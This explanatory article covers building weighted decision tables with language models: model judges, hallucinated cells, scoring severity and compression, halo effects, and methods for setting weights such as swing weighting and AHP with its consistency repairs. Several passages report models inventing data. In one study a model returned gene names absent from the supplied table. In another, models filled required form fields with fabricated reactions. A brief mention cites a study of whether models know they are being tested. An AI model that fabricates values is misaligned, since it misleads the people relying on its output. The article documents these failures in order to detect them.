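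Some evidence suggests that the wording of the instructions and the choice of scale affect a model's scores. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that more detailed instructions tended to make a model's scores more consistent across differently worded prompts, while changing the scale affected how reliable the measurements were. The effects can depend on the model. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), labelling the points of the scale with Roman numerals usually brought GPT-4o's scores closer to the reference scores but generally made DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models less accurate. A scale is therefore worth trying on two or three options whose scores are already known.

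### A source for every cell

The prompt above requires an exact quotation so that a program can search the document for it and reject the score if it isn't there. This catches invented quotations with almost no computation, but it doesn't check whether a real quotation supports the score. *EviBench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding products from incomplete evidence, has the same gap. It counts an answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained, cites a source it wasn't given or gives a wrong value. *EviBench* acknowledges that this may miss citations to sources that are available but irrelevant.

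Someone therefore has to read at least a sample of the quotations. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), which covers the environmental assessment of products, offers a simple way to record the results. Its reviewers marked each citation as correct and relevant, non-existent, real but irrelevant, or impossible to access. The last label keeps sources that nobody could check from being counted as correct.

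According to *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), a study of the open model GPT-OSS-20B, requiring an exact number of references can produce answers that meet the format but have no substance. It is better to require one relevant sentence or "unknown" in each cell than to require three sources.

The model should also write "unknown" when it can't find the evidence. If it leaves the cell blank, the company can't tell whether the evidence is missing or the model skipped the question. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests how well models extract data from documents, distinguishes fields that a model marks as empty from fields it leaves out, and counts invented values separately from omissions.

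### The cost of one invented cell

Suppose a model fills in the company's original table and reports A's reliability as 99.5% instead of 97.0%, perhaps by copying C's figure. A's reliability score rises from 0.40 to 0.90. With a weight of 0.2, that adds 0.100 to its total:

| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct table | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.634 | C |
| A's reliability entered as 99.5% | 0.655 | 0.589 | 0.634 | A |

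One wrong cell out of nine, on the criterion with the smallest weight, moves A from last place to first. A smaller error would also have put A first, since A overtakes C at a reliability of about 99.0%. All the figures look plausible and the arithmetic is correct, so checking the sums wouldn't expose the mistake.

If the model had returned "unknown" for A's reliability, the company could have calculated the range of A's possible totals. A's total without reliability is 0.475, and reliability can add anything from 0 to 0.2, so the final total lies between 0.475 and 0.675. C's total of 0.634 falls inside that range, so the company would have to find A's reliability figure before choosing between them.

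Some missing figures don't affect which option wins. If B's reliability were missing, B's total would lie between 0.429 and 0.629. C would win anywhere in that range, so the company could leave the cell empty. Treating "unknown" as zero in a spreadsheet hides which gaps matter and penalizes a service for having poor documentation.

### When models fill gaps with invented values

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene measurements and told them to select or rank genes using only the statistics in it. Each model repeated every task ten times. In one ranking task, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 returned only genes from the table, while Claude returned 20 identifiers per run that weren't in the table. These looked like real gene names, and the same ones recurred across runs.

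This failure may not be typical. Claude's selections had no overlap with the correct genes in any task that Riasat scored, including a simple filter that no gene in the table should have passed. Such a consistent fault could mean that the table never reached the model intact, but Riasat didn't establish the cause. The study also used only one dataset. Whatever the cause, a user would have seen a well-formatted answer that stayed the same when the question was repeated. Repeating the question would therefore have given false reassurance, but a few lines of code comparing the names with the table would have caught the problem.

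The answer format can cause models to invent information. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models questions that could not be answered from the material supplied. For example, the models had to describe how people reacted to a social media post, but they saw only the post and its counts of likes and replies, not the text of the replies. The question and the post stayed the same while the answer format changed. The table shows how often the models invented a reaction.

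| Model | Prose answer | Form that allows "insufficient evidence" | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 could detect that the evidence was missing, since it reported this almost every time when answering in prose. It invented an answer only when the form had no room to report the gap. Haiku avoided inventing answers by refusing to fill in the required form, which would stop an automated process but is easy to notice.

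The type of field also mattered. In a second test, a support ticket was based on a customer call that had never been transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a customer mood from the fixed menu in all 20 trials but never made up a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. A numerical score, like the menu, gives the model no way to report missing information, so a decision table made only of numbers is a risky format.

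Usman designed the questions to be unanswerable, so these percentages don't estimate how often models invent values for cells in ordinary tables. The results also varied with the subject. Sonnet invented a crowd's opinion in 90% of trials but never invented a customer's words. Anyone who relies on a model to answer "unknown" when information is missing should first test it by removing a known figure from the documents and checking what the model returns.

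### Severity and compressed scales

A model can also misjudge real evidence. Exam researchers have long known that markers differ in severity, with some consistently giving lower scores than others. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested models for this and other marking faults, registering the main hypotheses before collecting data. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, on its scale from 0 to 1,000.

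On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Yet all twelve models had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a model's correlation does not show how harsh it is. On four sets of English essays, the most and least severe models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. That compares the extremes of eleven models with a single pair of people, but on a fairer measure of spread the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people did.

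Severity doesn't change the ranking if one model scores every option and marks them all down equally, because every total falls by the same amount. The ranking can change if the scorer changes partway through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, which is 0.133 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the company scored A with the older version and C with the newer one, a drop of that size on every criterion would more than cancel C's lead of 0.079. Severity also matters when an option has to reach a minimum score.

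Adjusting each model's average to match ten human-marked essays cut the typical error from 191 points to 167, and using 100 essays cut it only to 160. The adjustment removes the general harshness but leaves the disagreements about particular essays. Newer models also seem to score harshly. The three that Rao and Callison-Burch tested in September 2026 gave lower scores than people did, on average, in six of seven sets of texts with graded scales, although the people may have been following marking conventions that the models were not given.

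Compression damages a ranking more than uniform severity does. A scorer compresses the scale by rating weak options too high and strong ones too low. If this happens on only one criterion, it has the same effect as reducing that criterion's weight. Suppose a model halves the gaps between the accuracy scores of A, B and C, giving 0.65, 0.42 and 0.52 instead of 0.80, 0.33 and 0.53. With the other scores and the weights unchanged, B's total is 0.631, C's is 0.626 and A's is 0.480. B now ranks first, even though the model put all three services in the right order on accuracy.

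On the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli found that the models' scores appeared severely compressed, with the weakest fifth scored 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this comes from error in the human marks, because the essays with the highest marks include some that the markers had overrated. The English essays each had two independent human marks, so Sunkavalli could sort them by one and compare the models with the other. Compression was clear in two of the four sets, absent in one and reversed in the last, so it depends on the task.

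Scores can also bunch at one end of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that models' ratings clustered near the top, producing many ties, and that they varied when the same request was repeated. If every option scores between 0.8 and 0.9 on a criterion, the company should check whether the options really are that similar. Anchors that describe how good options differ may separate the scores.

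### Halo

Halo effects, which separate calls are meant to prevent, can also change a ranking. A model influenced by A's accuracy might score its reliability at 0.60 instead of 0.40, which would raise A's total to 0.595 and put it ahead of B. Halo effects are hard to spot in a finished table because good services often are good in several respects.

Sunkavalli measured it by estimating how strongly the scores for different writing skills were still correlated after accounting for essay quality and model severity. The median correlation was 0.31 when six inexpensive models scored all five skills in one call, and 0.16 when they scored each skill in a separate call. The correlation fell for five of the six models. This exploratory test used 125 essays.

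This result is compatible with Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that separate calls generally didn't improve accuracy, because the two studies measured different things. Scores can become more independent without coming closer to human judgement. Separate calls seem most worthwhile when the company needs to know each service's strengths and weaknesses. If it only needs a rough total, there is little reason to use them.

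It is also unclear whether models show more halo than people. The planned comparison suggested that they do, but it used Portuguese essays for the models and English ones for the trained markers. When Sunkavalli later compared both on the same English essays, the models showed less halo. Their median was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the human markers ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

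### GPT-4's scores for climate policies

In a study published in March 2025, Bina and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania had GPT-4 fill an entire table from memory. The model scored 13 local policies, from green roofs to congestion charges, on emissions, adaptation and nine aspects of quality of life. Each query included a description of the policy and a definition of the criterion. The researchers gave all eleven criteria equal weight and ranked the policies with TOPSIS, a method that favours options close to an imaginary ideal and far from an imaginary worst case.

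For comparison, members of the group, mostly students with a few faculty members, also scored policies on the nine quality-of-life criteria. They had read about the policies but weren't experts. Eleven policies appeared in both exercises, and GPT-4 and the group had the same top four: two street design programmes, cleaner personal transport and nature-based projects such as wetlands. Bina and colleagues concluded that the two rankings roughly agreed and that GPT-4's scores were a credible starting point for discussion.

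The agreement stops after fourth place. The other seven policies form 21 pairs, and GPT-4 put only 10 of them in the same order as the people did, about what chance would produce. The human ranking combined nine methods, but using TOPSIS for both rankings lowers the match to 6 pairs. Food rescue programmes came fifth with the people and tenth with GPT-4. GPT-4's scores might have helped a town pick a shortlist, but they gave no useful guidance on the remaining policies. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

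### Which safeguards researchers have tested

Advocates of structured protocols often claim that these protocols limit hallucination. Testing this requires running the same task with and without the protocol and counting the unsupported answers in each version, which few studies do.

| Safeguard | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" as a permitted answer | Same form without that option (Usman) | Invention fell from 100% to 0% for GPT-5.5, but most open-weight models barely changed |
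| An instruction not to guess | Same required form without the instruction (Usman) | No effect on four of six models |
| Retrieved documents and weighted criteria | Other versions that also used documents | Better ratings from a language model; no count of unsupported claims |
| Criteria elicited from experts | Theoretical error calculations and case studies | No measured reduction in the main proposal |
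| A source for every score | No comparison without sources in *CritLens* | Users liked it; effect on errors unknown |

The option to abstain has the best evidence, but it works only with some models. Only telling a model not to guess is less reliable. This instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4% in prose answers, but most models still made up a value when a form required one. That part of Usman's experiment used only ten trials per model.

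*Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called RAD, which extracts criteria from documents, weights them and writes a report. On the logic of the reasoning, a language model preferred RAD's reports to those of a version without the weighted criteria by 65% to 71%. But every version had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show what retrieval contributed. The study also didn't count false statements, and a language model may prefer a report because it looks more rigorous.

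In a smaller but more informative test, RAD used prompt-writing guides to pick the better prompt in each of seven pairs. It chose correctly in five. In both failures, the guides didn't mention the feature that made one prompt better, so RAD couldn't retrieve it as a criterion.

In *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2026) propose using expert elicitation, asking an expert to judge combinations of factors and then giving the resulting rules to the model. They reduce the number of questions by assuming that an improvement on one factor never makes an option worse. For example, if an expert would pursue a grant for an innovative idea even without enough staff, there is no need to ask whether they would pursue it with enough staff.

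They warn that a model could miss nearly all the cases an expert would accept, but they based this on decision rules they constructed, so it illustrates what could happen if the model and the expert disagree. They cite a 2026 study by Sarma and colleagues in which decision trees from experts reportedly reduced false psychiatric diagnoses. That is encouraging, but a diagnosis can be checked against an outside standard, unlike a company's preferences.

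Having a second model check the scores protects against errors less than one might expect. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at cases where Jev, a specialized classifier, was confidently wrong. Three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Checking the scores against a document, or having someone who knows the subject check them, works better.

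A neat table can make invented or irrelevant scores look checked. In a trial of *CritLens*, eight users rated its evidence-tracing features between 4.4 and 4.8 out of 5 on average, and one thought the final report could serve directly as a buying guide. But each score in that report is the average star rating of the reviews that mention a criterion, so a five-star review that complains about a printer's scanner software raises the printer's score for that software. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, but a reader who sees a score linked to a real review could easily assume that the review supports it.

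The company can label each cell as measured, quoted, estimated by a model or unknown, and then check first the cells where a small error would change the winner. In the original table, B overtakes C if B's accuracy is 86.4% instead of 85%, or if B costs $6 less. The company can check B's reliability later, because B would still rank behind C even if its reliability were 100%.

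## Setting the weights

Once the company has its scores for A, B and C, the weights decide which service wins. It can get them in five ways.

| Source of the weights | What the user does | Whose preferences the weights reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | Gives each criterion a number | The user's, if the question names the ranges |
| A ranking and a formula | Puts the criteria in order | The user's order, with distances from the formula |
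| Trade-off questions | Says how much of one thing to give up for another | The user's |
| A model's proposal | Accepts or edits the numbers | Unknown until the user checks them |
| Past decisions | Supplies the records | Those of whoever made the decisions |

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) can belong to more than one row because the user or a model can make its pairwise judgements.

### Importance without a range

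People who are asked to weight criteria usually think about how important each one is in general, rather than how much the options differ on it. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, UK government guidance updated in May 2024, illustrates this mistake with a family buying a car. If every car on the list is about equally safe, safety can't help the family choose, so its weight should be low even though safety is important in general.

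Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, go further and argue that importance weights have no mathematical definition. They quote several textbooks that make the same point. In the bluntest quotation, from 1994, Ward Edwards and Hutton Barron called SMART, a weighting method Edwards had created, "not intellectually acceptable" because it ignored ranges.

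"Accuracy matters more than cost" is vague. It could mean that 15 points of accuracy are worth more than $40, or that a single point is, and these two claims lead to very different weights.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting avoids the problem by basing the weights on specific improvements. The company imagines a service with the worst figure on every scale: 80% accuracy, a price of $50 and 95% reliability. It then picks the figure it would most like to move to the best end of its scale. Suppose it picks accuracy. The improvement from 80% to 95% gets 100 points, and the company scores the other two improvements relative to it. If cutting the price from $50 to $10 is worth 60 points and raising reliability from 95% to 100% is worth 40, dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

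Because each question names both ends of a scale, the answer takes the range into account, and a narrower scale gets fewer points.

A model can conduct this interview without contributing any preferences of its own:

> Help me weight three criteria: accuracy (80–95%), cost ($50–$10) and reliability (95–100%). Don't suggest weights. Ask me to imagine a service with the worst figure on all three, and to choose which figure I would most like to move to its best value. Give that improvement 100 points. Then ask me how many points each of the other two improvements deserves. Repeat my answers before you calculate anything.

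Bohanec and colleagues advise against using chatbots to elicit preferences, so the user should check that the model has recorded the answers unchanged. The calculation is easy to do by hand.

Parnell and Trainor found that their students said they understood swing weights but still went back to importance weights for criteria that felt familiar. They designed a grid to prevent this. Its columns show how important a criterion is to the decision, and its rows show how much the criterion varies. A criterion that is very important and varies widely must get more weight than one in any other cell. But people have to judge for themselves whether a very important criterion that hardly varies deserves more weight than a moderately important one that varies widely. The grid also records the reasons for the weights. Analysts used it in a study of about 100 US Army installations for the 2005 round of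 base closures, and three experienced analysts needed several hours just to define its rows and columns.

When several people have to agree on the weights, Parnell and Trainor have each person spread 100 points over the criteria and ask those with unusual answers to explain them. The group votes again until it agrees on the order of the criteria, and only then the analysts average the numbers. They record any remaining disagreement and check later whether it would change the winner.

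In the UK guidance's worked example, a small change in the weights alters the ranking. Raising the largest weight from 50% to 60% and lowering two others puts option C ahead of option A by 83 to 82.5. The example also contains an error, because one of C's scores is 40 in the first table and 80 in the later ones. If that score were 40, A would stay ahead under the new weights by 82.5 to 75. A group debating the weights could easily overlook such an error.

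### Trade-off questions

The company could instead say how much it would pay for each improvement. Suppose it would pay up to $5 for each additional point of accuracy or reliability. The full 15-point accuracy scale is then worth $75, and the 5-point reliability scale is worth $25. The cost scale spans $40, so it is worth $40. Dividing each value by the $140 total gives weights of 0.536 for accuracy, 0.286 for cost and 0.179 for reliability. With these weights, C scores highest at 0.625, while A and B tie at 0.571.

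The company can check this result without using any weights. Compared with B, A offers 7 more points of accuracy (worth $35) and 2 fewer points of reliability (minus $10) for an extra $25, so the two are equal in value. C is $7.50 ahead of both. A manager who is sure that A is much better than B must value accuracy at more than $5 a point or care about something missing from the table.

Few people can give exact weights, and they may not have to. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as a set of permitted values. The user can narrow the set by giving upper and lower limits or by choosing between example options. An option wins only if it scores highest under every remaining combination of weights. For instance, if the company says it would choose B over A, that rules out 0.7/0.2/0.1, under which A scores higher.

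Limits on the weights can be enough to settle the choice. Suppose the company is sure only that accuracy should have a weight between 0.45 and 0.55 and that cost should have a weight of at most 0.4. C wins under every set of weights within these limits, so the company doesn't need to specify exact weights.

### From a ranking to weights

Ranking criteria is easier than assigning numerical weights. Analysts have used formulas to turn rankings into weights since at least 1981, and *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (Danielson, 2023) surveys the results. The user should rank the improvements, as in swing weighting, because ranking criteria by general importance has the same flaw as importance weights.

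Suppose the company ranks accuracy first, cost second and reliability third. Three common formulas give these results:

| Formula | Weights (accuracy / cost / reliability) | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | 0.500 / 0.333 / 0.167 | 0.550 | 0.592 | 0.625 | C |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.545 / 0.273 / 0.182 | 0.577 | 0.566 | 0.625 | C |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.611 / 0.278 / 0.111 | 0.603 | 0.536 | 0.600 | A |

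Rank sum gives the criteria 3, 2 and 1 points, and rank reciprocal gives them 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Both then divide by the total. The rank-order centroid is the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. For the criterion in position i out of N, it is:

wᵢ = (1/N) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/N)

With three criteria, the first weight is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611.

The company's ranking of the criteria is the same in all three cases, but A wins under the centroid formula and C wins under the other two. B could also win, because weights of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11 fit the same ranking and give B a score of 0.623 against 0.614 for C. The ranking therefore doesn't determine a winner, and whoever picks the formula supplies the rest of the trade-off rule.

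Researchers compare the formulas by simulation. They draw "true" weights at random, give each formula only their order, and count how often it finds the best option. In a 1996 study that Danielson cites, the centroid beat rank sum, rank reciprocal and equal weights. But the centroid is the average of all weights that fit the order, so it has an advantage when a simulation treats those weights as equally likely. Danielson, who helped develop a newer formula called SR, reports that it does better than the centroid, rank sum and rank reciprocal. He also cites a 2024 review that found no single best method when only the order is known.

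Asking how much the criteria differ in importance is probably more useful than refining the formula. In a method that Simos proposed in 1990, people rank cards labeled with the criteria and insert blank cards where they see a bigger gap. If the company put two blank cards between accuracy and cost and none between cost and reliability, it would show that it considers accuracy much more important than the others.

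### The AHP calculation

In AHP, the respondent compares every pair of criteria on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), which gives more information than a ranking. The usual question doesn't include the criteria's ranges, so the company should ask about specific improvements instead: how many times more valuable is raising accuracy from 80% to 95% than cutting the price from $50 to $10?

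Suppose the model gives a score of 3 to accuracy over cost, cost over reliability, and accuracy over reliability. These scores go into a matrix, with 1/3 entered for the reverse of each comparison.

| | Accuracy | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Cost | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reliability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The next step is to take the geometric mean of each row, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. This is the cube root of 9, or 2.080, for accuracy, 1 for cost, and the cube root of 1/9, or 0.481, for reliability. Dividing each by their sum, 3.561, gives weights of about 0.584, 0.281 and 0.135. With these weights, C scores highest at 0.609, followed by A at 0.592 and B at 0.548.

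The company's answers aren't quite consistent, though. If accuracy counts three times as much as cost, and cost three times as much as reliability, accuracy should count nine times as much as reliability, but the company said three.

The consistency ratio measures the size of this mismatch. Multiplying the accuracy row by the weights gives 1 × 0.584 + 3 × 0.281 + 3 × 0.135 = 1.832, and dividing by accuracy's own weight gives 3.136. The other two rows give the same figure. In a perfectly consistent matrix it would equal the number of criteria, 3. AHP calls this figure λ and calculates:

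consistency index = (λ − n)/(n − 1) = (3.136 − 3)/2 = 0.068

consistency ratio = consistency index / random index = 0.068/0.58 = 0.117

The random index of 0.58 is the average consistency index of three-by-three matrices filled in at random. A ratio of 0.117 means the company's answers are about 12% as inconsistent as random ones would be. This is above the usual limit of 0.1, so the matrix fails the consistency check.

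If the company changes its last answer from 3 to 5, the weights become 0.637, 0.258 and 0.105. The ratio falls to 0.033, which passes, and A now ranks first, scoring 0.616 to C's 0.595.

This is a reason to be cautious about the limit. Every comparison in the first set of answers fits the same order, with accuracy first, cost second and reliability third, and the only inconsistency is in how large the differences are. The limit is also a convention, and some researchers relax it. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) accepts ratios up to 0.15. By that standard the first matrix would have passed and C would have remained the winner.

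### Repairing a matrix

People and models often fail the consistency check. Han and colleagues discarded 12 of their 20 sets of student annotations partly for this reason. For *CritLens*, Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to build criteria trees for 20 decisions in areas such as travel, health and finance. Only 67 of the resulting 117 matrices (57.3%) met the 0.1 limit. The average ratio was 0.105 and the worst was 0.404. After automatic repair, all 117 passed, with an average of 0.007.

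The repair starts from a set of target weights, which CritLens users can set by dragging bars. The program calculates the ratios between those weights and converts each one to a value on AHP's 1-to-9 scale or its reciprocal. If the result still fails, the program searches for the passing matrix closest to the target ratios. It measures closeness by the logarithms of the ratios, so a change from 2 to 4 counts as much as one from 4 to 8. Wu and colleagues keep to whole numbers and their reciprocals because people can understand and check "three times as important" much more easily than "2.37 times as important."

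The company's first weights, 0.584/0.281/0.135, have ratios of 2.08, 2.08 and 4.33. The nearest values on the scale are 2, 2 and 4, which are perfectly consistent because 2 × 2 = 4. Using these values barely changes the weights, and C still wins, but it replaces all three of the company's answers.

Another approach is to keep two of the answers and change the third to be consistent with them. There are three ways to do this, depending on which answer was wrong.

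| Answers (accuracy over cost, cost over reliability, accuracy over reliability) | Weights | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 (original) | 0.584 / 0.281 / 0.135 | 0.592 | 0.548 | 0.609 | C |
| 2, 2, 4 (CritLens's rule) | 0.571 / 0.286 / 0.143 | 0.586 | 0.555 | 0.612 | C |
| 3, 3, 9 | 0.692 / 0.231 / 0.077 | 0.642 | 0.494 | 0.583 | A |
| 3, 1, 3 | 0.600 / 0.200 / 0.200 | 0.610 | 0.535 | 0.625 | C |
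| 1, 3, 3 | 0.429 / 0.429 / 0.143 | 0.507 | 0.632 | 0.625 | B |

All four repaired matrices have a consistency ratio of zero, yet each of the three services ranks first in at least one of them. The right repair depends on which answer the company would change, and that can't be calculated from the matrix. A repaired matrix represents the company's view only if the company has seen the new answers and agrees with them.

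CritLens also shows users which criterion causes the most conflict, so that they can make repairs themselves. In the Paris hotel case, the management professor changed one judgement about cancellation flexibility in three steps, and the ratio for that group of criteria fell from 0.183 to 0.080. Manual repair keeps a person in charge, but someone who watches the ratio while changing an answer may settle on the first value that passes. In the trial with eight users, those who knew little about AHP found the display abstract. A plainer approach would be to show users the three conflicting answers in words and ask which is wrong.

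### Weights proposed by a model

With a model, the user doesn't have to answer these questions. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation (2025)* gives an example that compares cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for security training, on ten criteria that require 45 pairwise comparisons. The researchers thought consulting a large group of experts would be too slow, so they asked ChatGPT 5's deep research feature to simulate a panel. They acknowledge that this is a key assumption. The consistency check that followed can't test it, because a simulated panel's answers may be perfectly consistent without matching what any real expert thinks.

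In *Large language models as virtual experts*, Memduhoğlu, Fulman and colleagues (2026) had six language models and ten regional specialists weight 14 criteria for choosing the site of a solar power plant. In the best setup, the correlation between a model's weights and the experts' consensus was 0.838, which approached the typical level of agreement among experts. Asking a model to act as a panel of experts worked better than asking it to reason step by step or giving it minimal context. The models tended to give too little weight to terrain and too much to infrastructure connections, and some models' weights changed much more than others' when they were asked again.

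This is encouraging for a first draft, particularly in a technical field where specialists mostly agree. However, 0.838 is the best result rather than a typical one, and a high correlation can hide errors in the weights that change the ranking. If experts give accuracy, cost and reliability weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A wins. A model that makes every difference between those weights half as large would propose about 0.517, 0.267 and 0.217. Its weights would have a correlation of 1 with the experts' weights, yet C would win and A would come last.

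The biases also matter more than an average suggests. For example, a company choosing between a flat site far from the grid and a steep one beside a substation would rely on the two kinds of criteria that the models misjudged.

Some researchers try to improve the proposals by basing them on documents. *Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind CritLens, groups passages from a set of documents by meaning and has a model turn the groups into a tree of criteria. Several agents then compare the criteria in pairs, and the program combines their answers by geometric mean, which gives consistent results whichever criterion comes first. If one agent judges accuracy to be twice as important as cost and another says eight times, the combined answer is 4, and the reverse comparisons, 1/2 and 1/8, combine to 1/4. An ordinary average would give 5 in one direction and 0.31, instead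 of 1/5, in the other.

According to Doc2AHP, purely numerical repairs can distort what the experts meant. Another agent, the leader, therefore gives advice in words, for example that safety should matter much more than cost. The program turns this advice into a constraint and finds the weights that best fit the combined matrix while satisfying that constraint.

Such advice can change the result. With the company's first matrix, a leader who insisted that accuracy should count at least three times as much as cost would change the weights to about 0.655/0.218/0.126, and A would win instead of C. That change would be right if the leader were the company's director, but in Doc2AHP the leader is another copy of a model, so its constraint adds no information about what the user wants.

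Wu and colleagues report that Doc2AHP clearly beat direct generation on film, hotel and beer data, in both the logic of its criteria and the accuracy of its decisions. That supports using documents to find criteria. Documents are a weaker basis for weights, because a hotel's past guests may have cared about breakfast while the next guest cares mainly about quiet.

### Weights fitted to data

Statistical methods can produce weights without anyone having to judge how important each criterion is. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) did this for Amazon software reviews in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*. They took the reviews with the most and the fewest "helpful" votes, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, score them on clarity of sentiment, expertise, specificity and consistency, and added word count as a fifth criterion. For each criterion,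 they measured how much the two groups' scores differed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and converted the differences between these measurements into AHP judgements. For example, a criterion at 0.60 counts as three times as important as one at 0.35, because the difference is 0.25 and 1 + 8 × 0.25 = 3.

In 300 random samples, no matrix had a consistency ratio above 0.04. These matrices are much more consistent than GPT-5.2's in the CritLens experiment, mainly because the design derives every judgement from the same five measurements, which leaves little room for contradiction.

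Bang and colleagues compared their weights with those from ordinary linear regression, which put 79% of the weight on review length and gave expertise and specificity negative weights. Their own method put 47% on length and gave the other two positive weights, which fits earlier research on what makes reviews helpful. It also ranked reviews by helpfulness more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.43 against 0.38. But it still gave consistency a small negative weight, which is undesirable because it means contradictions raise a review's score.

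The negative weight is calculated correctly, but the method measures which features separate popular reviews from unpopular ones, not what a person wants from a review. Entropy weighting has a similar limitation. It gives more weight to criteria on which the options differ more, so it accounts for spread, as swing weighting does, but it leaves out how much anyone values the difference.

Past decisions are more relevant because someone actually made the trade-offs. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS) (2026)*, which describes a scoring system for language models in finance, says the most rigorous way to derive weights is to record which outputs reviewers accept or reject, then use regression to find how much each criterion contributed. The result can still mislead if the situation has changed. A company that chose its last 50 suppliers on a tight budget would get a large weight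 for cost, even if its main problem now is downtime. Regression also can't separate the effects of criteria that always varied together in the records.

Researchers can apply the same technique to a model's own choices, but the weights then describe the model rather than the user. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (2026) does this for waiting times and opening hours in healthcare.

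### Weights in grading checklists

The largest experiments on weights set by a model come from a related task, in which a model grades chatbot replies against a checklist. Developers usually give every item the same weight, but Pan and colleagues point out that equal weights are also a choice that someone has to declare. Among the three services, equal weights rank C first, at 0.686, and A last, at 0.483.

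In *Not All Criteria Matter* (October 2026), Yang, Pan and colleagues tested whether a model could do better. They asked GPT-4.1 which of two checklist items mattered more for a given request, then asked again with the items reversed. They treated the items as equal if the two answers disagreed. Otherwise, they gave the more important item a fixed multiple of the other's weight in an AHP matrix. If the matrix was too inconsistent, they showed GPT-4.1 its earlier answers and reasons and had it compare all the pairs again.

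On all six benchmarks, the resulting scores identified the better of two replies more often than equally weighted scores did. Asking GPT-4.1 for all the weights at once helped much less.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights requested directly | Weights from pairwise questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
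| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

Asking about each pair separately seems to be essential. When GPT-4.1 compared all the pairs in a single request, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 75.8%, slightly below the accuracy with equal weights. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but newer models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.1 produced similar gains on the three benchmarks for which Yang and colleagues give the most detailed results. The researchers chose the fixed multiple and the consistency limit separately for each benchmark, which may inflate the results slightly. The method still beat its strongest competitor on average with every multiple of 2 or more that they tried.

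Fixed multiples can make a matrix fail the consistency check even when the model's answers are sensible, as the company's first matrix shows. If the multiple is 3 and a model ranks accuracy above cost and cost above reliability, all three comparisons get a 3, and the consistency ratio is 0.117, which is too high to pass. Yang and colleagues recognize this and use the ratio only as a relative sign of contradiction.

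The modest gains show that a model can estimate which items matter for judging a reply to a given request. But the benchmarks supply a preferred reply for each request, and a company choosing a service has no known correct choice to compare against.

The benefit may also depend on the model. In a study by He and colleagues, several models chose between replies either directly or by AHP, using weights they proposed themselves. A version of AHP that allows for uncertainty in the judgements raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 69.8% to 75.4%. The strongest model tested, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, scored 87.4% directly and did no better with AHP. Since AHP also made the models consider each criterion separately, the weights alone may not explain gpt-oss-20b's improvement.

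Another study from late 2026, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), seems to suggest that carefully chosen weights are of little use. It compared equal weights with the official importance weights of the PointRubric benchmark, using two models as graders (Mistral-7B and Qwen3.6-27B) and five ways of combining the scores. The official weights led to more perfectly ranked groups of replies in four of the ten settings, fewer in four and the same number in two. The difference was never larger than two percentage points.

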